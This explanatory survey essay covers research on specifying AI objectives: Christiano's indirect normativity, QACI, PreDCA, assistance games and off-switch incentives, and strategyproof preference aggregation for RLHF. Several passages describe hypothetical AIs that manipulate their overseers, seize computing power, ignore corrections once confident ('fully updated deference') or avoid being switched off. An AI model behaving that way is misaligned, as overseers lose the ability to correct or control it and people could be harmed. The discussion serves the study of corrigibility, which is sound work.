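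Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. For example, clickbait raises a user's immediate reward but makes her trust the recommendations less later, so a short-sighted system uses it and a more far-sighted one might not. YouTube looked into longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also propose a very cautious rule, under which the agent may act only if every reward function the person could end up with rates the plan at least as high as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but in his case it permits only doing nothing. It could also block an action that would help a person now because a version of her that will never exist would rate it worse than doing nothing.

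Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits bad influence in some case or forbids nearly everything. Their examples are tiny worlds in which the agent knows exactly how people's preferences will change, so the examples prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they would be. Carroll and colleagues remain fairly optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it.

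They also observe that changing the story behind one of these examples can reverse our verdict even if the mathematics stays the same. If the system had offered Bob piano practice, which he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could have been identical, and many people would be glad that it persisted. Kanwal and Tran therefore want to judge how a person's preferences develop over time, including whether she would endorse the changes on reflection and whether they came about through manipulation. Piano practice would probably meet these standards, and conspiracy theories probably wouldn't. But these are standards for how people ought to come to want things, so a designer who adopts them adds something to the objective besides satisfying preferences.

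## How could an agent pursue an objective that nobody can compute or write out?

No machine can compute Oesterheld's formula, and nobody can write out the preferences people would have after perfect reflection. An agent could still pursue such an objective if the objective has a definite value and the agent can make reasonable guesses about that value.

The definition of pi fixes its trillionth digit, but a gambler with a pencil can't work it out. If someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if the digit is 7, she should treat all ten digits as equally likely and value the bet at £1. So she should pay 50p for it but not £2.

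*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post on giving machines human values, uses a different example: the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This number is easy to define and far too large for anyone to count, but we can estimate it very well. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. An objective that nobody can calculate is much more useful to an agent if it can be estimated, like the number of primes, than if it can only be guessed, like the digit of pi. An agent that could only guess blindly about every action would have no reason to prefer one to another.

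The agent can choose by expected utility as before, but it now needs probabilities for how the objective would rate the consequences of its actions, as well as for the consequences themselves. Suppose its objective is to do what a group of wise people would approve of after a thousand years of thought, although nobody will ever assemble the group. The agent has to decide whether to drain a lake for farmland. It gives a 70 per cent chance that the group would rate this +10, and a 30 per cent chance that they would decide fish matter a great deal and rate it −40. Draining the lake therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. Leaving it alone is worth 0, so the agent leaves it alone.

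Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in which guessing is far easier than calculating. Simulating the universe from its beginning to find out what a particular boy in a particular room is thinking about would take an enormous amount of computing. But people can easily guess whether he is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle, and an AI that couldn't guess could ask them.

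Making such guesses well is still partly an open problem. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, which doesn't help an agent that hasn't found the proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys further obstacles for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to improve. Such an agent can't model the world in every detail, because the model has to fit inside the world. The agent also has to reason about itself as one more physical object.

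### Christiano's simulated deliberation

Indirect specification means defining an agent's objective through a process that would find it, instead of writing the objective out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The process might be, in the example that EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives, a rational agent working out what to value under idealised conditions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what he believed was the first precise goal of any kind that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences. His definition has four steps:

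1. Record one person's brain in great detail. The definition picks out a mathematical model that explains the recordings. A brute-force search through all possible models would find it, though nobody has to run the search.
2. Give this simulated person an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let her think for as long as she likes. She can make herself a pleasant place to live, copy herself, simulate other people to work with and develop minds wiser than her own.
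4. When they have finished, they output a number between 0 and 1. The AI's objective is to make this number as high as possible.

The last step looks odd because a fixed program with no input always produces the same number. But people with unlimited computing power could simulate our world too, see what the AI does in it and choose the number accordingly. The AI is in a similar position to the player in Newcomb's paradox, who chooses after the predictor has filled the boxes. If it followed causal decision theory, it might conclude that its actions couldn't affect the number.

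In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests a way to avoid committing to a decision theory in advance. The AI could estimate how good he would judge each action to be after idealised reflection, rather than how good he would judge each possible world to be. His reflection would then include what makes an action rational. He would need to understand the actions' consequences only as well as the AI does, because a benefit that the AI couldn't anticipate wouldn't influence its choice anyway.

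The AI doesn't run the simulation either. In the discussion of his summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano argues that if the AI can reason about the simulated person as well as we can, it will avoid whatever we suspect she would hate, such as torture. One commenter objected by changing the first step, replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can check against the recordings but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. The definition still picks out the same brain, because a brute-force search would in principle recover the recordings. We can still guess that the person would hate torture, but an AI that has only the definition can't, so for that AI the number is more like the digit of pi.

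Christiano replied that the AI could use people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted that the AI would know what to ask, since nobody has a formal definition of "torture" to give it. Another worry in the same discussion is that the AI might need enormous computing power to make good guesses. It might then take over the world's resources to get that power before it learned enough about human values to see why it shouldn't.

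The simulated people also have to look at the AI at some point, because their number has to depend on what it does, and this may let it influence them. If they simulate it, it could act in ways that persuade or trick them into choosing a number that is easy to raise. One commenter considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole. Another replied that the people inside should let nothing in from the AI until they know how to study it safely. That seems sensible, but it relies on them becoming wise enough to resist manipulation before they look. A later post on the same forum, *an argument against indirect normativity*, reports a further objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post doesn't explain the objection, but the replies connect it with blackmail.

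A simpler version of this problem arises for any agent that can influence what it learns about its own goals. Suppose a machine will ask its owner tomorrow whether to make red paint or blue, and it expects to earn 10 points if she says red and 5 if she says blue. It has a reason to talk her into red. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents have incentives like this and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids them. Roughly, the designer promises the machine 5 extra points if she says blue, so it gains nothing by influencing her answer.

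People have also doubted whether the simulated person would be a good judge. She would soon realise that her situation was hypothetical, which might change how much she cared about real people, or about other hypothetical ones. With unlimited power over her surroundings, she might put the work off indefinitely and enjoy herself. If her considered view were selfish, she might tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of us. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that choices about the simulation are themselves ethical choices. For example, a designer might leave out hunger because hungry people tend to think less clearly and be less generous, but being able to go hungry may be part of what gives people empathy.

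This design serves one person's judgement, and everyone else matters only as much as she decides they do. It produces preference utilitarianism only if she comes to accept that theory. Using it would require an AI that could reason well about the definition, as well as detailed enough data about a brain. Christiano himself called it an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

He later proposed a version that replaces the imaginary people and surroundings with a chain of future people living in the real world under the AI's protection, and defines utility through their judgements. These people would be more like us, and any AI capable of gaining power should already be fairly good at predicting people like them. But the chain might lead to people in very unlikely futures, whom the AI would have little reason to be good at predicting. The people would also have a conflict of interest.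 If they grew wiser and realised that something in their past had gone wrong, they might keep quiet, because if they said so, the AI would choose a different future in which they never existed.

### QACI

Question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which Leake developed at the research organisation Orthogonal, also relies on a person's hypothetical judgement but doesn't need a model of a brain. A computer first generates a large file of random data, the "question", and sends it to a user. The user has a day to think about it and then sends back another file, the "answer". The AI starts work only after that, with an objective that depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

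For example, the imagined question could be "What utility function represents human values?" The user's imagined answer becomes the question for another version of the same day, in which the user tries to improve on it. This continues until an answer starts with an agreed phrase that means the work is finished, followed by a mathematical formula. A chain of 10,000 answers would contain about 27 years of thought. The same person would start each day on the same morning, knowing nothing about the earlier days except what is in the file. The file can include software and notes, so the user could pass on a great deal.

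The random data marks the place in the world where the AI should look. A string of 1,000 random bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so a given string is extremely unlikely to occur anywhere by accident. A mathematical definition can therefore refer to the place where this data occurred and specify what the user would have sent back if different data had been there. Copies of the file could exist elsewhere, and a sufficiently contrived rule for reading data could find it in almost anything, so the definition has to favour simple ways of locating it.

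Orthogonal considers it easier to define a goal in terms of a string of bits than to define a physical goal such as making as many diamonds as possible, because a string of bits is the same under any theory of physics. The physical goal would require a definition of "diamond" that still works if our physics turns out to be wrong.

Because the day is over before the AI starts, the AI can't change what the user would have said. Leake's later version also gives it a fixed function that scores actions and takes no input, so the AI can guess the scores but can't alter them. The AI chooses a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. Leake expects the action to be building and launching a better AI, so a mistake at this stage could have enormous consequences, and the user couldn't correct the first AI afterwards.

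Leake accepts that this AI wouldn't care about our world in itself. Given the chance, it would seize computing power to improve its guesses and might kill everyone in the process. The designers would therefore have to confine it until it produced its answer. And if it guessed by simulating the user in great detail, the simulated users might be moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake.

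Designers need both a formal goal and an AI that can find actions that serve it. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson write out the goal mathematically and say they believe they have filled in most of the critical details. But the paper doesn't provide the AI, and nobody has checked that its mathematics would pick out the right day in the real world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* suggests that the past user's hypothetical answers might also settle which decision theory to use and how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of. The answers can't settle everything, because the designers have to give the AI a prior over possible worlds before it can look for the user in any of them.

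Orthogonal acknowledges that QACI gives power to the user who answers the question. If that person wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would try to make diamonds. Leake suggests that several people could each answer questions and work together, which would spread the power a little more widely.

### PreDCA

In PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, the AI looks for algorithms rather than physical objects, as Oesterheld later suggested doing. It works out which programs are running in the world, which of them are agents, and which of those agents came before it and should get its help.

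To find the programs, the AI considers hypotheses about what each program outputs as well as hypotheses about the physical world. A program is running if the world would look different if the program's output were different. For example, if multiplying 7 by 8 gave 57, a shop's till would display a different total, so the till runs a multiplication program. A brick would look the same, so it isn't running that program. If this test works, it might also solve the problem of overlap in Oesterheld's formula. The mathematics behind the test, infra-Bayesian physicalism, extends ordinary probability theory to agents that can't settle on a single probability for everything.

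Next, the AI scores how agent-like each program is. For a given utility function u, Kosoy's measure is

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as the program, judged by u)

If a shopper chooses between a red and a green fruit ten times and picks red every time, only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well at "pick red things", so g is 10. Her g is much lower for most utility functions. The AI gives each utility function u a weight proportional to 2^(g − K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of u. If "pick red things" takes 4 bits to describe, its weight is 2⁶, or 64. A goal that lists her ten choices one by one also has a g of 10, but it would take about 10 bits to describe, so its weight is about 1.

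K works like Oesterheld's simplicity prior, and g replaces his likelihood. This measure deals well with the club chess player who might secretly want to lose. Since she usually wins, nearly every random policy would do at least as well at losing, so the score for "wants to lose" is close to zero.

One objection is that the penalty for complicated goals could fail if a person lives long enough. Suppose describing a woman's brain takes 1,000 bits and she makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices. She has a sensible goal that takes 50 bits to describe, and she pursues it imperfectly, so one random policy in 2³⁰⁰⁰ does as well. That goal scores 3,000 − 50 = 2,950. But only one random policy in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ would match all her choices, so the goal "do exactly what this brain does" scores about 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. The AI would conclude that she wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included, and would find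 nothing to help her with.

The calculation assumes that a random policy makes each choice by coin flip. If the policy instead comes from a random computer program, with short programs more likely than long ones, the chance of getting an exact copy of her brain is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, however many choices she makes. So g can't exceed about 1,000, and the degenerate goal scores about zero. If one random program in 2³⁰⁰ did as well as she does at her sensible goal, that goal would score 250 and win easily. But adding a short clause that counts one of her repeated mistakes as part of her goal might still improve the score.

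After finding the agents, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the woman who switched it on, but also her cat, which could have chewed through the cable, and perhaps distant aliens who could have invaded long ago. Kosoy suggests choosing among them by combining a rough scientific model of what humans are like with a test of how quickly each agent's actions could affect the AI. The AI then rescales and combines the utility functions of the people it has identified. It uses their preferences from before it existed, so it gains nothing by changing what they want now.

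A powerful AI might also consider it likely that it is living in a simulation built by someone who wants to mislead it about whom to serve. To protect the classification from this, Kosoy proposes throwing out any hypothesis in which one of the precursors looks malicious. In follow-up notes, she conjectures that this may be unnecessary, because an AI and a user who share a world and start with similar assumptions should come to agree about who the user is. She isn't sure whether the conjectured theorem would also require them to have similar utility functions, which would make the argument circular. By 2023 she had renamed the approach physicalist superimitation.

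PreDCA could serve one user or a group of people, but its classifier is supposed to exclude animals such as cats. To use it, the designers would have to finish the mathematics, find a reliable way to recognise humans and build an AI around this theory of reasoning. Kosoy's concerns include possible holes in the definition of a precursor and the lack of a concrete plan for the classifier. She also worries that once the AI is confident it has identified the right people and their utility functions, it will defer to them only as far as those functions require.

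### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows how the reward depends on what happens, so the machine has to learn this from what the person does.

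This gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose a robot gardener could cut down an old apple tree. If the owner wants the tree gone, cutting it down is worth 10 to her, and if she is fond of it, cutting it down costs her 10. The robot can cut it down now, switch itself off (worth 0), or ask her and do as she says. If she always answers correctly, the expected values are:

| Robot's probability that she wants it gone | Cut it down now | Switch off | Ask first |
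| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 |

Asking is always best here because it keeps the robot from cutting down a tree she loves. For the same reason, the robot has no motive to disable its off switch. If she reaches for the switch, she is probably telling it something about what she wants.

But the benefit of asking falls from 4 to 0.1 as the robot becomes more confident. If interrupting her reduces the payoff by 0.2, a robot that is 99 per cent sure will cut the tree down without asking. It may also ignore her if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time and tells the 99 per cent confident robot to stop. By Bayes' theorem, it should still think there is about an 84 per cent chance that she wants the tree gone, so it carries on. With these stakes, the robot does better by obeying her only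 if her error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no further reason to let them correct it.

This is dangerous if the robot has the wrong model of her, though if its confidence were justified, it would usually be doing what she really wanted. Suppose its list of possible preferences covers only light, shade and fruit, and the tree provides none of the things she seems to value. She wants to keep the tree because her father planted it. Nothing on the list explains why she says "stop", so the robot treats it as a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which errors like this remove the machine's incentive to accept being shut down. A designer could reduce the risk by including a much wider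 range of possible preferences, but then the robot would learn more slowly and need more computation.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot that knows more than its owner may have a reason to avoid the off switch, even if she never makes a mistake with the information she has. For example, the robot might see that a tree is rotten and about to fall on the house, while she can't. If it can't explain this to her, cutting the tree down without asking may be best for both of them. The paper also shows that allowing limited communication can make the best strategy less deferential.

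For years, researchers studied assistance games mainly in very small worlds, because the machine has to plan for every possible preference at once. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a much larger world, the building game Minecraft. Their assistant helped someone build a structure without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person wanted. They extended AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, with a neural network that predicts what the person will do and what will earn a reward. The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning, and it reduced the number of actions real people needed to finish their buildings. This is good evidence that the mathematics can work beyond toy examples. But wanting a house of a certain shape is far simpler than most of what people want, and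 the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

The basic assistance game serves one person. Russell's principles refer to human preferences generally, so with more people the designer again needs weights to combine their preferences. The machine also needs a prior over what people might want and a model of how their choices reveal it, which behaviour alone can't supply. Because the machine keeps learning, it can follow people's preferences as they change, whereas QACI and PreDCA rely on preferences from before the AI started. But this can also give the machine a reason to change people's preferences itself.

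### Compared with Oesterheld's formula

An agent might be able to estimate Oesterheld's formula for simple comparisons, as we estimate how many primes lie below a given number. But some of the formula's sums may have no definite value, which would leave the agent nothing to estimate. Other results depend on the programming language used to define the simplicity prior, as in the example where eight rocks outweighed a switching device. An agent that pursued the formula directly would have no reason to treat such a result as an error.

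The two designs that rely on hypothetical deliberation handle this better. If the simulated people in Christiano's proposal or the user in QACI considered Oesterheld's formula and found that rocks determined what happened to everyone else, they could revise or reject it, or adopt it if they thought it was right. PreDCA, the design that most resembles Oesterheld's formula, has no such stage and would share some of the formula's dependence on a programming language. In an assistance game, people could object to the rocks' influence, and the machine would usually have a reason to take the objection into account while it was still uncertain.

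All four designs achieve this partly by serving far fewer beings than Oesterheld's objective, which includes every structure in the world. Christiano's proposal and QACI start from the judgement of one person or a small group, PreDCA looks for the humans who came before the AI, and Russell's machine learns from human behaviour. This keeps switches and rocks from counting directly, but it excludes mice too. An AI will look after mice if the people it serves care about them, but otherwise even ten million shivering mice would make no difference to what it does.

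## What happens when people misreport their preferences?

People might lie to an agent that adds up their utilities because lying can get them an outcome they prefer. Suppose the agent is choosing a holiday for Ann, Ben and Cy. For the coast, the city and the mountains, Ann's utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0, Ben's are 0, 0.7 and 1, and Cy's are 1, 0.5 and 0. If they all report honestly, the coast wins with a total of 2.0 and Ben gets his worst option. If Ben instead reports 0, 1 and 0.9, as if the city were his favourite, the city wins by 2.1 to 2.0. Ben's true utility rises from 0 to 0.7, but the group's true total falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

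Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because Ben's false report also runs from 0 to 1. Lying is riskier, though, if he doesn't know what the others want. If Cy liked the mountains best and reported 0, 0.5 and 1, Ben could get the mountains by being honest. If he told the same lie, they would all go to the city and he would be 0.3 worse off.

Ann and Cy can exaggerate too. Suppose they like the city nearly as much as the coast and would each honestly give it 0.9. The city should then win by 2.5 to 2.0. But if Ann reports 0 for the city, its total drops to 1.6 and the group goes to the coast. She gains 0.1, but the group's true total falls by 0.5. If everyone reports only 0s and 1s, the agent is just counting votes, and the reports no longer show how strong anyone's preferences are.

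### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others report. Adding up reported utilities is not strategyproof, and in the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that hardly any other rule is either. Their theorem applies to rules that meet three conditions:

- Each person submits a ranking of the options, and the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
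- The answer is always a single option, and chance plays no part in it.
- At least three of the options can win, each for some combination of rankings.

If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship. One particular person always gets whichever of the possible winners she ranks highest.

The theorem needs all three conditions. If only two options can win, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. Some rules are also strategyproof when people's preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose three flatmates are choosing a temperature, and each prefers settings closer to her own ideal. If they use the median, the middle one of the three requests, no one gains by misreporting. If their ideals are 19, 21 and 23 degrees, the median stays at 21 even if the flatmate who wants 19 asks for 10.

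Collecting utilities instead of rankings doesn't help. Suppose Ben could change the winner from x to y by reporting different numbers with the same ranking. He would then gain by reporting whichever numbers elect the option he prefers, even when the other numbers were true. So a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can depend only on the rankings, and the theorem applies to it.

In 1977 Gibbard asked which rules could turn people's rankings into a lottery over the options without ever letting anyone raise their expected utility by lying. Every such rule amounts to a random draw among simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking alone or can only select one of two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must choose any option that everybody ranks first, the only such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person, with probabilities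 fixed in advance, and chooses that person's favourite. In 1980 the economist Aanund Hylland proved the same for rules that use people's full utilities.

In the holiday example, a random dictator picks the coast with probability 2/3 and the mountains with probability 1/3. The expected total is 1.67, compared with 2.0 if the coast were always chosen. The city would give 1.8, but it can never be chosen because it is nobody's favourite.

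In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) adapt a result by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when the others' reports determine a menu of outcomes for each person and she gets her favourite from it. An agent that adds up reports does not always meet this condition. Given what Ann and Cy report, and a scale from 0 to 1, Ben can bring about the coast or the city but not the mountains. He prefers the city, but his honest report gets him the coast.

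### Making people pay for their influence

The economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way to add up utilities without rewarding lies, which is to put prices on the menu. The agent still picks the option with the highest reported total, but each person pays for the loss that their report causes the others. Without Ben, the group would go to the coast, which is worth 2.0 to Ann and Cy together. The city is worth only 1.1 to them, so getting it would cost him 0.9:

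| | Coast | City | Mountains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's and Cy's total | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| What Ben would pay | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Ben's true utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ben's utility after paying | 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Ben's lie now leaves him 0.2 worse off, so he may as well be honest. This works in general because a person's utility after paying is

own true utility + the others' reported total − the best total the others could have had without this person

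Ben's report cannot change the last term, so he does best when the agent maximises his true utility plus the others' reported total. The agent does this if he tells the truth.

Honest people may also have to pay. Without Ann, the city would win, so she pays 0.2 to get the coast, and Cy pays 0.3 for the same reason. The money has to leave the group. If it went to Ben, he would have a reason to exaggerate how much he likes the city, because that would make Ann and Cy pay more.

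The more serious problem is that the agent now has to measure utility in money. Suppose one unit of utility is worth €100 to Ann and to Cy, but €1,000 to Ben because he is much richer. In euros, the totals are 200 for the coast, 810 for the city and 1,000 for the mountains. They go to the mountains, and Ben pays €200, which is worth only 0.2 units of utility to him. Everyone has been honest, but the true total utility is 1.0, half of what the coast would have given. To correct for this, the agent would need to compare what money is worth to each of them. If it relied on their own statements, they would have a reason to lie about that too.

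Researchers have adapted such payments for language models. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), Haoran Sun and colleagues consider several groups that submit reward models for training one system and pay according to what they report. Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken (2024) apply the idea to advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. Payments suit advertisers, who already measure success in money. But in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Charging poor people for having unusual needs would also be hard to justify for an agent meant to serve everyone.

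Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan (2024) reward labellers with influence instead of money, gradually giving more weight to those who turn out to be most accurate. This makes sense when the labels have right answers, but we have no independent record of how much Ben likes the mountains to check his report against.

### One dishonest labeller

Kleine Buening and colleagues study lying in RLHF. In their model, k people each compare n fixed pairs of outputs. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of an output's features, such as its accuracy and length, and she usually marks the output with the higher reward. A dishonest labeller instead marks the pairs as someone with different weights would, in order to change how the trained system behaves. The designer wants the highest average reward across all k people.

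One method for combining different people's preferences estimates each labeller's weights separately and then maximises the sum. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can ruin the result almost completely. In an example close to theirs, there are eleven labellers and the method accepts weights of up to 10. Ten labellers care only about accuracy and the eleventh cares only about jokes, each with a weight of 1. One output has 0.99 units of accuracy. The other has 0.01 units of jokes and 1 unit of bullet points, which nobody cares about. The accurate output is worth 9.9 and the other is worth 0.01. But if the eleventh labeller claims to give bullet points a weight of 10, the second output appears to be worth 10, and the method chooses it.

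She can do so much damage because the honest labellers' weights are only a tenth of the largest weight the method accepts. If the method rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, her claim would count for 1 against their 9.9, and she would have much less power. But Ben's lie shows that a common scale doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

A method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller has a similar weakness. In another of the paper's examples, a labeller pretends to dislike a feature she doesn't care about. The compromise the method would have chosen now appears to give her no reward, so the method picks a different option, and her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

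Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite output, worth 1 to her. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and every other output is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice gives a total of 9.9. A dictator, whether fixed or chosen at random, would pick her own favourite, for a total of about 1. A rule that can only select from two fixed outputs will probably miss the shared second choice if there are enough other outputs. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the loss remains even when the method knows exactly what everyone reported.

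This bound is for the worst case. In the holiday example, the random dictator still gets 83 per cent of the best total. A designer who knows something about people's preferences may be able to do better than the bound.

### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the pessimistic median, which works for a restricted class of problems:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her labels, with a margin of error.
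2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights instead of the average.
3. Consider every combination of weights within the margins of error, and choose the policy whose worst case is best.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration, as it did for the flatmates. If three labellers give politeness weights of −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and the first labeller can't lower it by claiming −100.

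The method also works only if the system can raise or lower each feature independently. The system then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. The labellers are in effect voting on each feature separately, so nobody has a reason to lie about politeness to influence length. The holiday example doesn't meet the independence condition, because no destination combines Ann's beach with Ben's mountains. Features of text are often linked too. For example, a much shorter answer usually contains less detail.

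Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the labels are noisy. Noise could make a labeller who slightly prefers polite answers seem to dislike them, so she could gain by exaggerating her preference. Her maximum gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that her comparisons cover the full range of things the system might do. Such exaggeration doesn't weaken the paper's guarantee for the group, since it only makes the method less likely to misread what she wants.

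According to the paper, total welfare approaches the optimum as the numbers of labellers and labels grow. But one part of the possible loss is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of pairs each one labels. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to label a hundred times as many pairs to keep that part the same.

The preprint's proof also assumes that the median of many people's weights will be close to their average, which isn't always true. In the earlier case of a lukewarm 70 per cent and a passionate 30 per cent, the average would favour the minority, but the median would favour the majority however many people took part. The method prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strong people's preferences are, even when they report that strength honestly.

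The preprint contains proofs but no experiments. Kleine Buening and colleagues presented a version at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and its abstract contains the same main claims, including the 1/k bound.

### Voting on one decision at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues have people vote on individual decisions instead of features. They consider a system that answers a stream of either/or questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each person's utility is again a weighted sum of features. The effect of the system on everyone's welfare then depends only on what they call its impact:

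ψ = average over all questions of (p − ½) × α

where α is the difference between the two options' features, and p is the probability that the system picks the first option.

Suppose the system faces two equally common questions. In the first, one patient has waited four years longer than the other. In the second, one patient would gain two more years of life. If the system always favours the longer wait but tosses a coin on the second question, its impact is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1 year of waiting and 0 years of life. To get a person's welfare, we multiply each part of the impact by her weight for that feature and add the results. Someone who gives each year of waiting a weight of 3 is therefore 3 units better off than if the system had tossed a coin on both questions.

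This makes the problem much simpler, because a designer can ignore the system's parameters and consider only which impacts are possible. Any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible, and a person's welfare is proportional to the impact. Maximising total welfare therefore becomes a standard linear optimisation problem.

The designer can also let people vote on each question, with each person's vote going to the option that her reported weights favour. The rule could be a simple majority, or any other rule that follows a unanimous vote and never makes an option less likely to win because it got more votes. All such rules are strategyproof, because each person's welfare is a sum over the questions and a false vote on one question cannot make her preferred answer to it more likely.

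This is compatible with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because the model doesn't allow every possible preference. For example, nobody in the model can want today's kidney to go to the patient who has waited longest if yesterday's went to a younger patient, but not otherwise. In real life, people might have such preferences.

A system that picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote has the same expected impact as a random dictatorship, but the designer doesn't have to draw a name each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with fixed parameters can reproduce everyone's expected welfare by randomising its answers, exactly in most cases and as closely as we like in the rest.

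But a random dictatorship can do very badly when a few people care much more than the rest. Suppose nine people prefer X to Y by 1 unit each, and a tenth prefers Y by 10. Y is better by 1 unit in total, so always choosing Y beats a coin toss by 0.5. The random dictatorship chooses X nine times out of ten, which is 0.4 worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship guarantees no positive fraction of the best possible welfare. This is worse than the 1/k in the example with ten labellers, where nobody had more than 1 unit at stake.

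### What exaggeration does to ordinary RLHF

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, if the training questions are like the later ones and their other assumptions hold, the resulting model has the same impact as a system that picks a random labeller for each question and copies her answer. RLHF isn't strategyproof, because people's labels are noisy and a labeller always gains by seeming a little more certain than she is. If she slightly prefers one answer, she will sometimes mark the other, but she can move the model closer to what she wants by marking her favourite every time.

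But the most she can do is mark it every time, and she controls only her own share of the labels. So one liar among eleven labellers with equal shares has much less power here than in the bullet-point case, where the method added up separately estimated weights. Once everyone consistently marks what they prefer, nobody can gain any more by lying, but the labels then contain no information about how strong anyone's preferences are.

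### Four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare a strategyproof rule would sacrifice, using four sets of choices from earlier studies. In the first, participants chose which patient should get a kidney. In the second, nineteen people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices about who should receive donated food. The third set came from the Moral Machine, an online survey of trolley problems, and the fourth from 2,387 people who compared responses by language models. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and calculated how everyone would fare under different rules.

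A random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in these datasets, because none of them had a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a majority with weak ones. People in the kidney and food studies differed mostly in how strong their preferences were, while those in the Moral Machine and language-model data disagreed about which features were good or bad. The loss was smaller where the typical majority was larger.

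In the language-model data, some people did worse than they would have if coin tosses had made the decisions. This happened under the random dictatorship, RLHF and even the rule that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. This protected the people who were doing worst, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that loss came from a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy without lowering everyone else's welfare. Such a minimum also gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly a decision would affect them, and the proofs of strategyproofness don't cover it.

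These results suggest that the loss from requiring strategyproofness may be smaller in practice than the worst cases imply. But the calculations assume that everyone chooses honestly, so they don't show how often people would lie. Like RLHF, they also equate strong preferences with consistent choices. The model also fitted some people poorly. When tested on choices the researchers had held back, it predicted about 88 per cent correctly in the kidney data but only 60 per cent in the Moral Machine data, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

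### Learning from behaviour instead

An agent could learn what people want from what they do instead of asking them. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues extend assistance games to a robot that serves several people. They point out that the impossibility theorems about voting apply here too, since people who know the robot is watching can act misleadingly. But misleading behaviour has a drawback for them that a false answer on a form doesn't, because they have to live with what they pretend to choose.

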